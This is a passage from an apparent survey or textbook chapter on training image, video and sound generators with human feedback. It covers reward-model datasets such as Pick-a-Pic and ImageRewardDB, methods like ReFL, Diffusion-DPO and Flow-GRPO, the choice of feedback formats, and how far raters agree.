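For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired raters through an annotation company to build a dataset called ImageRewardDB. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Raters scored each picture from 1 to 7 for prompt match, overall quality and fidelity, which means that things have the shape they should have (Spider-Man, for example, should have two legs). They also ticked boxes for faults. The most common fault was a deformed body, which appeared in about a fifth of the pictures. Raters then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt. The guidelines told raters to put fidelity and harmlessness above prompt match in most cases, but a picture that matched the prompt clearly better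 could win if it was only slightly worse in other ways.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, employed 57 contractors without special training in art for the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD). Their guidelines combined personal and general aesthetic appeal with prompt match and image quality, and gave priority to looks. Prompt match decides only when the pictures are about equally attractive. One example prompt asks for a cat with two horns on its head. The first picture gives the cat elf ears instead, and the second is blurred and malformed. The guidelines rank the first higher, and would do so even if the second matched the prompt better.

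*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended this dataset with pictures from newer generators, 57,759 high-quality photographs, and about 332,000 pictures generated by Midjourney users, along with those users' picks. Except for the Midjourney pictures, 9 to 19 raters judged each pair on aesthetics, prompt match and overall coherence. To qualify, raters had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

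| Collection | Who chose | What they judged | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 users of a web application | Personal preference | 583,747 |
| ImageRewardDB | Hired raters | Prompt match, fidelity, harmlessness | 136,892 |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | Aesthetic appeal, prompt match, quality | 798,090 |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 raters per pair, and Midjourney users | Aesthetics, prompt match, coherence | 1.17 million |

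The Pick-a-Pic figures are for the training set in the original paper. *FestDPO* (2026) gives 851,293 pairs for the second version.

The totals are not directly comparable, because a rater who ranks four pictures settles six pairs at once. Most of HPD v2 consists of 107,515 such rankings, each by a single person, which give 645,090 comparisons. HPDv3 has many more judgements per pair, but Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where the raters' agreement gave more than 95% confidence in the winner. That rule removes careless votes and also pairs on which people's tastes differ, such as a choice between a watercolour fox and a photographic one.

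Each team trained a reward model on its collection, producing PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3. PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. HPSv3 started from a vision-language model and predicts a range for each score instead of a single number, so its predictions can reflect more uncertainty when the choice between images is close.

The reward models learned different preferences. PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, slightly above the researchers' colleagues, while ImageReward scored 61.1%. Raters' instructions may partly explain the difference. Mannering and colleagues found that ImageReward favoured attractive faces less than the reward models trained on the other collections did. None of the four collections records where in the picture a fault lies, but RichHF-18K, a smaller collection,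 does.

### Choosing the best of several pictures

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the generator unchanged. The system generates many pictures for one prompt, scores them all and shows the user the one with the highest score.

Kirstain and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts and 100 pictures for each. They varied the starting noise and added phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed" to the prompts. Raters, again friends and colleagues, preferred PickScore's choice to a random picture made from the plain prompt in 71.4% of comparisons, and to a random picture from the full set of 100 in 82.0%. The added phrases don't explain the gain, since the average picture made with them seems to have been worse than one made without them. PickScore's choice also beat CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons, so learning from people's choices added something to a plain measure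 of how well a picture matches its prompt.

Ma and colleagues add a stage before this one. Several generators each draw a few pictures for the prompt, and HPSv3 picks the generator whose pictures score highest on average. That generator then draws more batches, from which HPSv3 again selects the best.

The drawback is that drawing 100 pictures to show one takes about 100 times the computation. If the developer trains the generator instead, most of the extra computation happens once, during training.

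### Following the reward's gradient

Because the reward model and the generator are both networks, a developer can trace the score back through the picture into the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues built their training method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), on this idea:

1. The generator starts from noise and runs normally until a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40.
2. From there it jumps straight to an estimate of the finished picture.
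3. The reward model scores the estimate.
4. The developer computes how each weight affected the score through that last jump, and adjusts the weights to raise it.
5. Ordinary training on real pictures continues alongside, so that the generator does not fit itself too closely to the reward model.

Xu and colleagues chose the last ten steps after looking at how ImageReward scored estimates made at different steps. All estimates made before step 15 scored badly. The scores of good and bad pictures began to separate between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the two could mostly be told apart by score. Always using the last step made training unstable.

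*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes DRaFT, a more thorough version that carries the calculation back through every drawing step. This lets the score affect the early steps, when the picture's layout takes shape, but it needs more memory and computation. Shortened variants go back through only some of the steps. ReFL and DRaFT are special cases of one algorithm and differ in where the backward calculation stops.

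### DPO for diffusion models

DPO needs probabilities for whole outputs, which are impractical to compute for a diffusion model. The usual solution is Diffusion-DPO, which works on the individual denoising steps instead of the finished picture. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) presents it as the core method of its kind.

The developer takes a winner and a loser from a collection such as Pick-a-Pic and adds noise to both. The model in training and the reference model each try to predict the noise. If the model has become better than the reference at cleaning up the winner, it has also become more likely to draw pictures like it. In simplified form, the loss is:

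$$L = -\log \sigma\left(c\left[(e_w^{ref} - e_w) - (e_l^{ref} - e_l)\right]\right)$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the model's squared errors on the noisy winner and loser, and $e_w^{ref}$ and $e_l^{ref}$ are the reference's. The constant $c$ plays the same role as β in ordinary DPO. If all four errors start at 0.10, and training lowers the model's error to 0.09 on the winner and raises it to 0.11 on the loser, the bracket becomes 0.02. With $c$ at 50, the gap is 1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

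With this formula, the loss can fall even as the model gets worse at drawing both pictures. If the model's error rises to 0.12 on the winner and 0.15 on the loser, the bracket is 0.03 and the loss falls further. A developer who watches only the loss would not notice that the model had become worse.

With DPO, developers don't have to generate new samples for every update or run a separate reward model, and this is as true for images as for text, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. The drawback is that the training images usually come from other generators. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), for example, trains on Pick-a-Pic v2 and compares its method with four earlier ones trained on the same data. The image pairs in that dataset came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of Stable Diffusion XL and a model of similar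 age. A strong 2026 generator trained on them would learn which of two dated images people preferred, which may have little to do with its own remaining faults.

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by having people choose between two pictures drawn by the generator itself. The method, D3PO, needs new human choices whenever the generator has changed a good deal.

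### Reinforcement learning on flow models

Reinforcement learning relies on random variation in the model's behavior, but a flow model follows a fixed route from noise to picture. Liu and colleagues introduced variation by adding a little random noise at every step and adjusting the step's direction to compensate, so that the overall mix of pictures stays the same. This makes the probability of each step easy to compute, though the probability of the finished picture is still hard to compute.

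For every prompt, the model draws a group of pictures and a reward model scores them. Each picture's score counts only relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the score of picture $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three pictures of the fox score 21, 22 and 23, their values of $A$ are about -1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes the steps that led to the third picture more likely and those that led to the first less likely. Every step behind a picture gets the same value of $A$, including steps that made no difference. Here too, a penalty discourages the model from drifting from the original. When Liu and colleagues removed this penalty while training on PickScore, different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures.

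Generating so many pictures is slow. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per picture during training and returned to 40 afterwards. The rougher pictures were evidently good enough to rank, since the final reward was no lower, and training was more than four times as fast.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward raised its PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. On PickScore's scale, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap of 1.59 into a predicted win rate of about 83% for the new pictures. People would probably prefer them less often than that, because the model was trained to raise this score. There is some independent evidence of improvement, because the model's score on ImageReward, which was trained on the choices of other raters under other instructions, also rose from 0.87 to 1.28 on a different set of prompts.

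The same method works without human choices when a program can check the result. Liu and colleagues rewarded correct spelling in pictures of signs, and accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

### How often people prefer the trained generator

Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and had people rank the new model's pictures against those from the original model and several other methods. People ranked the new model's pictures above the original's in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users, and in 58.5% on 90 prompts written to be difficult.

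The other methods used the same reward model less directly. The best of them, which sorted its training pictures by score and labelled the poor ones as "weird", had a 55.2% win rate against the original model. Another method, RAFT, generates pictures, trains on those with the highest scores and repeats. Its win rate fell from 49.9% after one round to 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and to the limited quality of the pictures it trained on. They had designed ReFL and gave all the methods the same settings, so the other methods may not have performed as well as they could.

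*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test with current generators and voters from outside the research team. The researchers trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, where several of them work. They combined it with automatic checks, such as whether every requested object appears, and used reinforcement learning to train two open generators. Arena's visitors then judged the results in the site's usual blind comparisons.

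| Generator | Arena score before | Arena score after | Implied win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram-4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 | 53% |

The gain for FLUX.2-dev is well outside the margins of error, but the gain for Ideogram-4, which was already the better generator, is not much larger than the margins. Arena's visitors supplied both the training votes and the test votes, so the result shows that the models moved towards those visitors' taste. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from the votes and how much from the checklists.

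ReFL in 2023 and FLUX.2-dev in 2026 improved by similar amounts, each winning about six in ten comparisons with the untrained model, although the two tests had different raters and very different starting models. A user who sees one picture from each model will still often prefer the untrained model's picture. Picking the best of 100 pictures did better, winning about seven in ten comparisons.

### Video and sound need several scores

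An overall ranking loses information about still pictures. Xu and colleagues' raters scored prompt match and fidelity separately, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. A ranking can lose more information about video, because a video has more qualities to judge. Liu and colleagues name realism, smoothness and coherence as goals a video generator has to balance, and prompt match and the visual quality of individual frames also matter.

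Suppose a prompt asks for a fox that wakes up and walks out of the library. In clip A, the fox moves beautifully but stays in the room. In clip B, it leaves, but its legs pass through each other. If the rater votes for A, the vote gives a reward model no information about whether the rater preferred the motion or the lighting. After many such votes, a generator might even learn to keep the fox asleep, because that avoids errors in how it walks.

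Now suppose the rater gives clip A 5 for motion and 2 for prompt match, and gives clip B 2 for motion and 5 for prompt match. With equal weights, the clips tie. A developer who cares more about following instructions can give prompt match more weight. The developer can also see during training if motion improves while prompt match gets worse.

For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,725 human comparisons covering text, images, video, sound and 3D objects, each judged against a written criterion. For a video of a dog playing with a ball, one criterion is whether the dog touches the ball in a physically believable way and another is whether it looks playful. One sound prompt asks for a woman's speech followed by a dog barking and whimpering. Raters preferred the second recording for how clearly the woman speaks and the first for how well the listener can tell the sounds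 apart. A single vote on that pair would have recorded only one of these preferences.

The collection is a test set. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote its criteria and made all the judgements, so it reflects few people's views. After a first check, they discarded 15% of the remaining examples because their preferences conflicted. The best existing model that Jin and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the students 66.5% of the time when ties were allowed. Models did particularly badly on generated sound. The training set that Jin and colleagues built for their own reward models does little to address this weakness, because its 317,000 pairs are mainly for text, images and video.

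Some generators now produce picture and sound together. An and colleagues list LTX-2.3, from March 2026, as one of them. Raters of such clips also have to judge whether the sound is in time with the picture, for example whether a bark comes when the dog opens its mouth.

### What developers do now

Training on human choices is now normal for image generators. According to Mannering and colleagues, most models in Arena's ranking of open-weight image generators have had some form of it. Published reports give more detail about the training method than about the raters. The Kandinsky 5.0 report, for example, describes training the generator through the reward's gradient, as in ReFL and DRaFT. Part of the Flow-GRPO team worked at Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generators, but their experiments cover only still images and don't show how Kuaishou trains Kling.

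Choices made on one company's product can also influence its competitors' models. Midjourney trains on its users' picks, and Ma and colleagues gathered picks from the same users on the chat service Discord to train HPSv3. Any developer who uses HPSv3 as a reward is therefore training partly on the preferences of Midjourney's customers.

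## How should raters be asked for feedback?

A Midjourney user who picks one picture out of four doesn't tell the company why. The company could instead ask users to score pictures, mark flaws or write comments. It would learn more from each answer, but users would have to do more work.

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, tested four ways of asking about descriptions of short videos. In one of their examples a person carries paper towels, but the description reads "Person carries bags of books up the stairs." A developer could ask raters about it in at least eight ways:

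| Format | What the developer learns | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | The description is wrong | Watch the clip and click |
| Comparison | It is worse than another description | Read both and choose |
| Ranking | Its place among several descriptions | Read them all and put them in order |
| Score | Roughly how bad it is | Choose a point on a scale |
| Marking errors | "Bags of books" is wrong | Find the wrong words |
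| Correction | "Bags of books" should be "paper towels" | Find the wrong words and type the right ones |
| Free text | Whatever the rater thinks worth mentioning | Compose a sentence |
| Pointing | Where in the picture the problem is | Click on the place |

A rough way to compare the formats is to count the possible answers. In information theory, an answer chosen from $n$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A yes/no answer or a comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits. A ranking of four outputs has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most 4.6 bits. It gives six pairwise comparisons, but some of them follow from the others, so the total is less than six bits. A rater who can mark any combination of words in the eight-word description above has 256 possible answers, or at most 8 bits.

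These are upper limits, and an answer that the developer could have predicted carries less information. In HalDec-Bench, people judged 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences about images to be false. At that rate, a yes/no check of one sentence yields about 0.35 bits on average. Yes/no feedback therefore becomes less informative as models make fewer errors.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scores are easy to combine but that raters calibrate them differently. If one person gives a picture 3 and another person gives a second picture 4, the gap may come from the raters rather than the pictures. Having the same person compare both pictures removes that problem but doesn't show how much better the winner was. Some developers therefore let raters answer "slightly better" or "significantly better".

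Evidence from outside multimodal models suggests that it takes many quick answers to replace a detailed one. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), on robots that work with people, describes yes/no ratings as fast and easy to give but says that training requires more of them. In *LILO* (2025), a system that searches for the option a person would like best, one written message could be more useful than 8 to 16 comparisons or scores. The gain in efficiency is smaller than these counts suggest, because a message takes longer than a click, and *LILO* doesn't compare the effort each requires.

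Comparing whole groups of outputs might also save time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a trial in which experts gave feedback for 21 minutes with a group-comparison tool and for 21 minutes by comparing ordinary pairs. Feedback from the group tool produced the better agent in seven of ten sessions. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the group tool would still occur about 17% of the time.

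### Four questions about the same pictures

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how much the feedback format matters for image generators. The study collected more than 100,000 judgements of how well pictures from four generators matched their prompts. Raters gave an overall score, marked the words of the prompt that the picture got wrong, answered a separate question about each element of the prompt, or chose between two pictures side by side.

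Raters agreed most when the question was narrow. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On prompts written to test particular skills, such as counting or colour, alpha was between 0.67 and 0.75, depending on the generator, when raters marked words or answered questions about elements. It was between 0.56 and 0.59 when they gave overall scores and averaged 0.49 when they made side-by-side choices.

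Suppose a prompt asks for a fox asleep in a library, and the picture shows the sleeping fox but no library. Two raters can easily agree that "library" is the word the picture got wrong, but disagree about whether the picture deserves 2 or 4 out of 5.

Narrow questions can lead to low scores for correct pictures, though. For a prompt that specified no cars, a language model wrote a question about whether there were cars in the picture. Pictures that followed the prompt therefore scored badly on that question. Marking words and giving overall scores didn't have this problem.

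The format can also change which generator looks worst. On prompts drawn from existing collections, Imagen had the lowest average when raters gave overall scores, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did when they answered questions about elements. Not all such gaps were statistically significant. More importantly for training, ratings from the three formats other than comparison correctly predicted which of two pictures raters would choose only about 70% of the time. A developer who wants to know which picture people will pick still has to ask for comparisons, even though raters agree on them less.

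### Half an hour of watching and correcting

Shahriari and colleagues studied what happens when people have to keep giving feedback. They assigned each participant one of four formats: yes/no, marking wrong words, correcting wrong words, or free text, in which participants could rewrite the description and add details. Each participant had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips, so anyone who finished spent an average of at most 18 seconds per clip.

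The researchers took the descriptions from an existing video dataset and controlled how many were wrong. Half were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two and 10% were wrong throughout. The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 participants because their work fell below a minimum quality. That left 136, with 31 to 35 in each group. The participants received extra course credit, and their median age was 20.

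To compare such different kinds of answer, the researchers divided each description into components. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: the person, the action, the clothes and the place. The quality score was the number of components the participant handled correctly, divided by the total:

$$Q = \frac{\text{components correctly kept, corrected or removed}}{\text{components in the description}}$$

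If the pile was towels, a participant who marked "clothes" scored 1 and one who marked nothing scored 0.75. A participant in the yes/no group who missed the same error scored 0, because each answer was right or wrong as a whole. Participants who corrected or rewrote could score above 1 by adding accurate details. The scale therefore favours free text, as Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge, and changes over the session are more informative than the differences between formats.

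Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by marking. Correcting and free text were the slowest, with no significant difference between them over the whole session. Everyone sped up, mostly between the first 25 clips and the second 25. This was probably due to practice, since quality didn't drop.

Quality fell in the last 25 clips, most of all for free text. Free text had scored highest in each of the first three quarters, but it now scored below both marking and correcting. Participants writing free text also became faster than those making corrections. Shahriari and colleagues think the writers were tired or bored and gave less detail, while marking and correcting kept people's attention on individual words.

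Tiredness may not be the whole explanation. Writers too slow to reach the 76th clip contributed nothing to the last quarter, so those who remained may have been hastier. Either way, free text is worth asking for in short sessions, while marking or correcting is safer in longer ones. These writers were students with no stake in the result, so quality may fall at a different point for paid, experienced raters.

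### Did the models learn from the feedback or read it?

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two open vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, to judge whether a description of a clip was accurate. They also had Llama 3, a language model, turn the simpler kinds of feedback into full sentences, to see whether this gave the benefit of free text without asking people to write it.

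| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Yes/no, expanded by Llama 3 | 78% | 26% |
| Marked errors | 80% | 57% |
| Marked errors, expanded by Llama 3 | 76% | 39% |
| Corrections | 84% | 68% |
| Corrections, expanded by Llama 3 | 85% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Richer feedback generally went with higher accuracy, and yes/no answers did well for how little time they took. Having Llama 3 expand those answers lowered accuracy, especially for Video-LLaVA, which fell from 65% to 26%. The stairs example shows why. Given only the description and the answer "no", Llama 3 had to guess what was wrong, and might have changed the stairs and kept the books. A correction already contained "paper towels", so Llama 3 only had to put those words in the right place.

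The rest of the table is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used only 10 clips. The researchers used 80 of their 100 clips for training and another 10 for tuning. Scores such as 84% can't come from ten single judgements, so the test probably repeated the same ten clips with feedback from different people.

A bigger problem is the prompt, which contained the description, then the person's feedback, and then the question, "Does the above information accurately describe the video?" In the yes/no version for the stairs clip, the feedback was that the user had been asked whether the description was correct and had answered no. A model could copy that answer without looking at the video.

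Shahriari and colleagues present this as the prompt for both training and evaluation, and they report no test with the feedback left out, so the jump from 40% to 80% may come largely from the model reading the answer in the prompt. The free-text version gave the model two descriptions that disagreed, which is also a strong hint. The experiment shows that models can use a person's comment on a clip and that an invented comment can mislead them. Training on feedback is meant to improve models on clips that nobody has commented on, and the experiment doesn't show how much each format helps with that.

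The RLHF-V tests are better evidence on that question for corrections, because the trained model had to describe images without help. Nobody has yet tested all four formats as carefully with the same amount of rater time for each.

### Pointing at the flaw

Faults in a picture can be harder to describe precisely in words than errors in a sentence. "The left hand looks odd," for example, is vague. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) built an interface that let raters click on the fault. They used it to collect RichHF-18K, a dataset of feedback on about 18,000 generated pictures, most of them meant to look like photographs.

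For each picture, the rater worked through these steps:

1. Click on every place where something looks implausible, such as a hand with six fingers or a floating lamp.
2. Click on every place where the picture contradicts the prompt.
3. Click on the words of the prompt that the picture left out or got wrong.
4. Score the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, prompt match, aesthetics and overall quality.

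The researchers had raters mark flaws with points instead of boxes because points were much faster to place. Each click counted as a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, so a few clicks could cover a large flaw. Raters scored the picture as a whole last, after they had looked for faults.

Three people rated each picture. The researchers averaged their scores, took a majority vote on the words, and merged the discs into a map that most strongly highlighted the places all three had marked. The three scores differed by no more than one point for about 85% of the pictures.

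The 27 trained raters spent around 3,000 hours on the task. That averages ten minutes of paid time per picture, or more than three minutes for each rater who judged it, far more than a simple choice would need.

Raters can't always point to a fault in the picture. If the prompt asks for a fox in a library and the picture shows a fox in a field, there is no obvious place to click for the missing library. Liang and colleagues told raters to mark only the word in the prompt in such cases, but still found the cases ambiguous, and think this made the maps of prompt errors less reliable than the maps of implausible regions. Raters also marked more faces and hands than they should have, partly because people naturally look at them, so the researchers regularly asked raters to be less fussy.

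### What a single preference score leaves out

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict all of this feedback from a picture and its prompt. They compared its scores with those of PickScore, the reward model trained on people's choices in Pick-a-Pic, and two simpler networks trained on the new ratings. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the raters' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

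| Model | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Prompt match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, trained on the new ratings | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the new ratings | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Liang and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

PickScore's scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with how plausible the pictures looked, although the pictures came from the same collection it was trained on. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the correlation was calculated across many prompts. PickScore was trained on pairs of pictures made for the same prompt, so nothing in its training made scores for different prompts comparable. It may be better at identifying the more plausible picture within a single prompt than the correlation suggests.

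The simpler networks still show that asking about plausibility makes a large difference. Even ResNet-50, an old image network that doesn't read the prompt, reached 0.50 after training on the plausibility scores. Liang and colleagues' better model design presumably accounts for much of the rise from 0.50 to 0.69. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the clicks and marked words from that of the four scores.

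The model was not as good at finding the words that a picture got wrong. Raters had marked about 61% of the words it flagged, but it found only 34% of all the words they had marked.

### Repairing a picture from a map of its flaws

A map of flaws can be used to repair a picture as well as to judge it. Liang and colleagues' system predicts where a new picture looks implausible and makes a mask from the worst areas, slightly enlarged. Muse, an image generator, then repaints only the masked areas. It makes several versions, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted plausibility.

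The examples look convincing, and the raters had not seen any pictures from Muse. But the examples come with no count of how often a repair succeeded or made things worse.

The evidence for the predicted scores is better. The researchers had Muse draw eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the best picture for a prompt if its predicted score was high enough, and trained Muse on the pictures they kept. Six people then compared the new Muse with the old one on 100 other prompts, judging only plausibility. They preferred the new version in 52% of cases and the old one in 17%, and saw little difference in the other 31%.

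That result required only a score for each picture, not a map. The clicks were the most distinctive part of the dataset, but the main evidence that they are worth paying for is the repair examples. Clicks would be most useful to a developer who wants to edit pictures or find out what a generator keeps getting wrong.

### One reply or the whole conversation

People often work with a multimodal model over several messages. A user might ask for a picture of a vase, then ask for the vase to be moved further to the left. A rater can judge each reply separately or the conversation as a whole.

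Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, asked raters to score both individual replies and whole conversations that mixed text and pictures. Raters first scored each reply on four points: whether the text and picture matched, how good the picture looked, whether the reply fitted the conversation so far, and how good the writing was. They then scored the whole conversation on five other points, including whether the model had remembered earlier requests, kept a consistent style and completed the crucial steps of the task. The dataset contains 32,459 human preference annotations.

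Rating each reply separately helps developers see which one failed, which they couldn't tell from one middling score for the whole exchange. In an example from the raters' guidelines, a user uploads a picture of a cake and asks for help improving the design. The model suggests frosting but doesn't supply a new picture, so it loses points. When the user asks again, the model produces the picture and gets full marks.

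Reward models predicted human preferences better when trained on judgements of single replies than on judgements of whole conversations. But some faults are visible only in the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues describe models that gave plausible, well-rated replies while drifting from the user's request and leaving out important steps. A developer who collected only ratings of single replies would train the model to keep making these mistakes.

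Asking raters for more scores doesn't always produce proportionally more information. Ratings of picture quality and of how well the picture matched the text were strongly correlated, at up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that people need to see a picture clearly before they can judge whether it fits the text. The correlation could also come from a halo effect, in which an attractive picture raises all of a rater's scores.

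Raters seem to score more consistently when they write down their reasons. Chen and colleagues report that agreement rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gains they list are smaller. Agreement rose from 83.7% to 88.3% on crucial steps, from 82.8% to 87.2% on the match between text and picture, and from 84.1% to 85.8% on picture quality.

AI agents wrote both sides of these conversations, and 30 full-time workers rated the results. The raters were therefore judging whether a model had met the needs of an imaginary user. A real user might have lost patience after the first reply about the cake, or might have wanted only the advice.

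### Buttons in products

Real users give most of their feedback through quick controls such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down doesn't show the developer whether the user found the answer false, too long, rude or slow to arrive. Many users never press either button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A menu of reasons after a thumbs-down would help, but it would require another click.

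Showing users two answers side by side has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other comparison, except that the person choosing also wrote the question. When a user picks one of four pictures, the developer gets three comparisons, because the user preferred that picture to each of the others. A full ranking would give more, but few people would rank pictures they don't intend to keep. A click may not show that the user liked a picture, since they may have enlarged it only to inspect a fault.

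The richest feedback in a product is often the user's next message. A user who writes "Look again, nobody is on the motorcycle" is correcting the model without being asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how useful such messages are for text-only models by having a language model revise answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the fault in question more often, yet in most settings an AI judge preferred those made without it. A company that relied on such a judge might conclude that its users' complaints were useless and stop collecting them.

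### Editing a model's draft

Correcting a draft is usually quicker than writing from nothing, but the draft can influence the person who corrects it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people's judgements stay too close to whatever they saw first.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on how people check supposed AI output, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a number that an AI had supposedly read from it, and participants had to decide whether the number was right. The researchers had written the numbers themselves and planted errors in some of them. If participants thought a number was wrong, half only had to say so, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

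The people who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% against 66% for the others, and the small difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. In training data, false alarms are easier to catch than missed errors, because a false alarm leaves a typed correction that someone can check, while a missed error looks the same as any other approved answer.

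People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. As with the Houston airport, spotting an error can take outside knowledge. Asking for corrections can't help when a rater doesn't see that anything is wrong.

Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more errors than sceptical ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, so the experiment shows when people accept errors but not how much the suggestions changed their judgement.

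*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that a language model's suggestions anchored crowdworkers on a text task with deliberately ambiguous material, and leaves open whether experts would resist better. The students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) rejected many of a model's suggested labels, so people don't simply accept every suggestion they see.

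Heavy editing doesn't prove that raters judged independently of the model either. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people divided videos into labelled segments, starting from a model's draft. They left only 24.2% of the model's segments unchanged, but they never deleted one. They moved a segment's boundaries, renamed it, split it or merged it with another, so they may still have followed the model on where the events in the video were.

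The same could happen with RLHF-V's corrections, because its raters edited the model's answers. A rater who would have begun with the mountains behind the motorcycle may never mention them if the model didn't. A developer could check for this by having some raters describe the picture before they see the model's answer, then comparing their descriptions with what the other raters left in or added.

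## How far do raters agree, and whose judgement counts?

Two raters compare the same two pictures of a fox in a library, one a watercolour and the other photographic, and choose differently. How the developer should use their votes depends on why they disagreed.

Two raters may disagree because one of them clicked without looking. Researchers catch careless raters by planting questions with an obvious answer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) asked 106 people to compare a sensible reply with a nonsensical one, and 12 failed.

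The instructions may also mean different things to different people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the problem. Clearer instructions can help. The HPD v2 guidelines, for example, told raters to put how an image looks ahead of how well it matches the prompt.

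A rater's judgement can change from day to day with mood, tiredness or whatever they happen to notice first. Raters also differ in taste, and some prefer watercolours to photographs. Disagreements about taste are information about users, so a developer who removes them makes the data worse.

### Measuring agreement

The share of cases in which two raters agree is hard to interpret, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. In simplified form:

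$$ICC_k = \frac{V_{outputs}}{V_{outputs} + V_{raters}/k}$$

$V_{outputs}$ is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the outputs' typical scores. $V_{raters}$ is the variance that raters add by being strict, generous or careless, or by having different tastes, and $k$ is the number of raters whose scores the developer averages.

Suppose pictures' average scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points around each picture's average. The variances are 10² = 100 and 15² = 225, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rater is 100/(100 + 225), or 0.31. Averaging nine raters reduces the second variance to 225/9 = 25, which raises the ICC to 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. By a common guideline, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

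The raters are no more alike in the second case than in the first. An ICC of 0.80 for nine raters means that another nine similar people would give much the same average ratings. Individuals may still disagree a great deal, and a minority with different tastes may be just as large.

### Hearing a reply and reading it

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliable raters are when they hear a reply instead of reading it. They took 100 exchanges, each with two replies, from PRISM, a public collection of people's conversations with language models. One group of raters read the replies, and another heard a speech generator read them aloud. About nine people in each group scored each reply from 1 to 100.

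| | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for one rater | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| ICC for the average of about nine raters | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average gap in scores when a rater named a winner | 28 points | 42 points |
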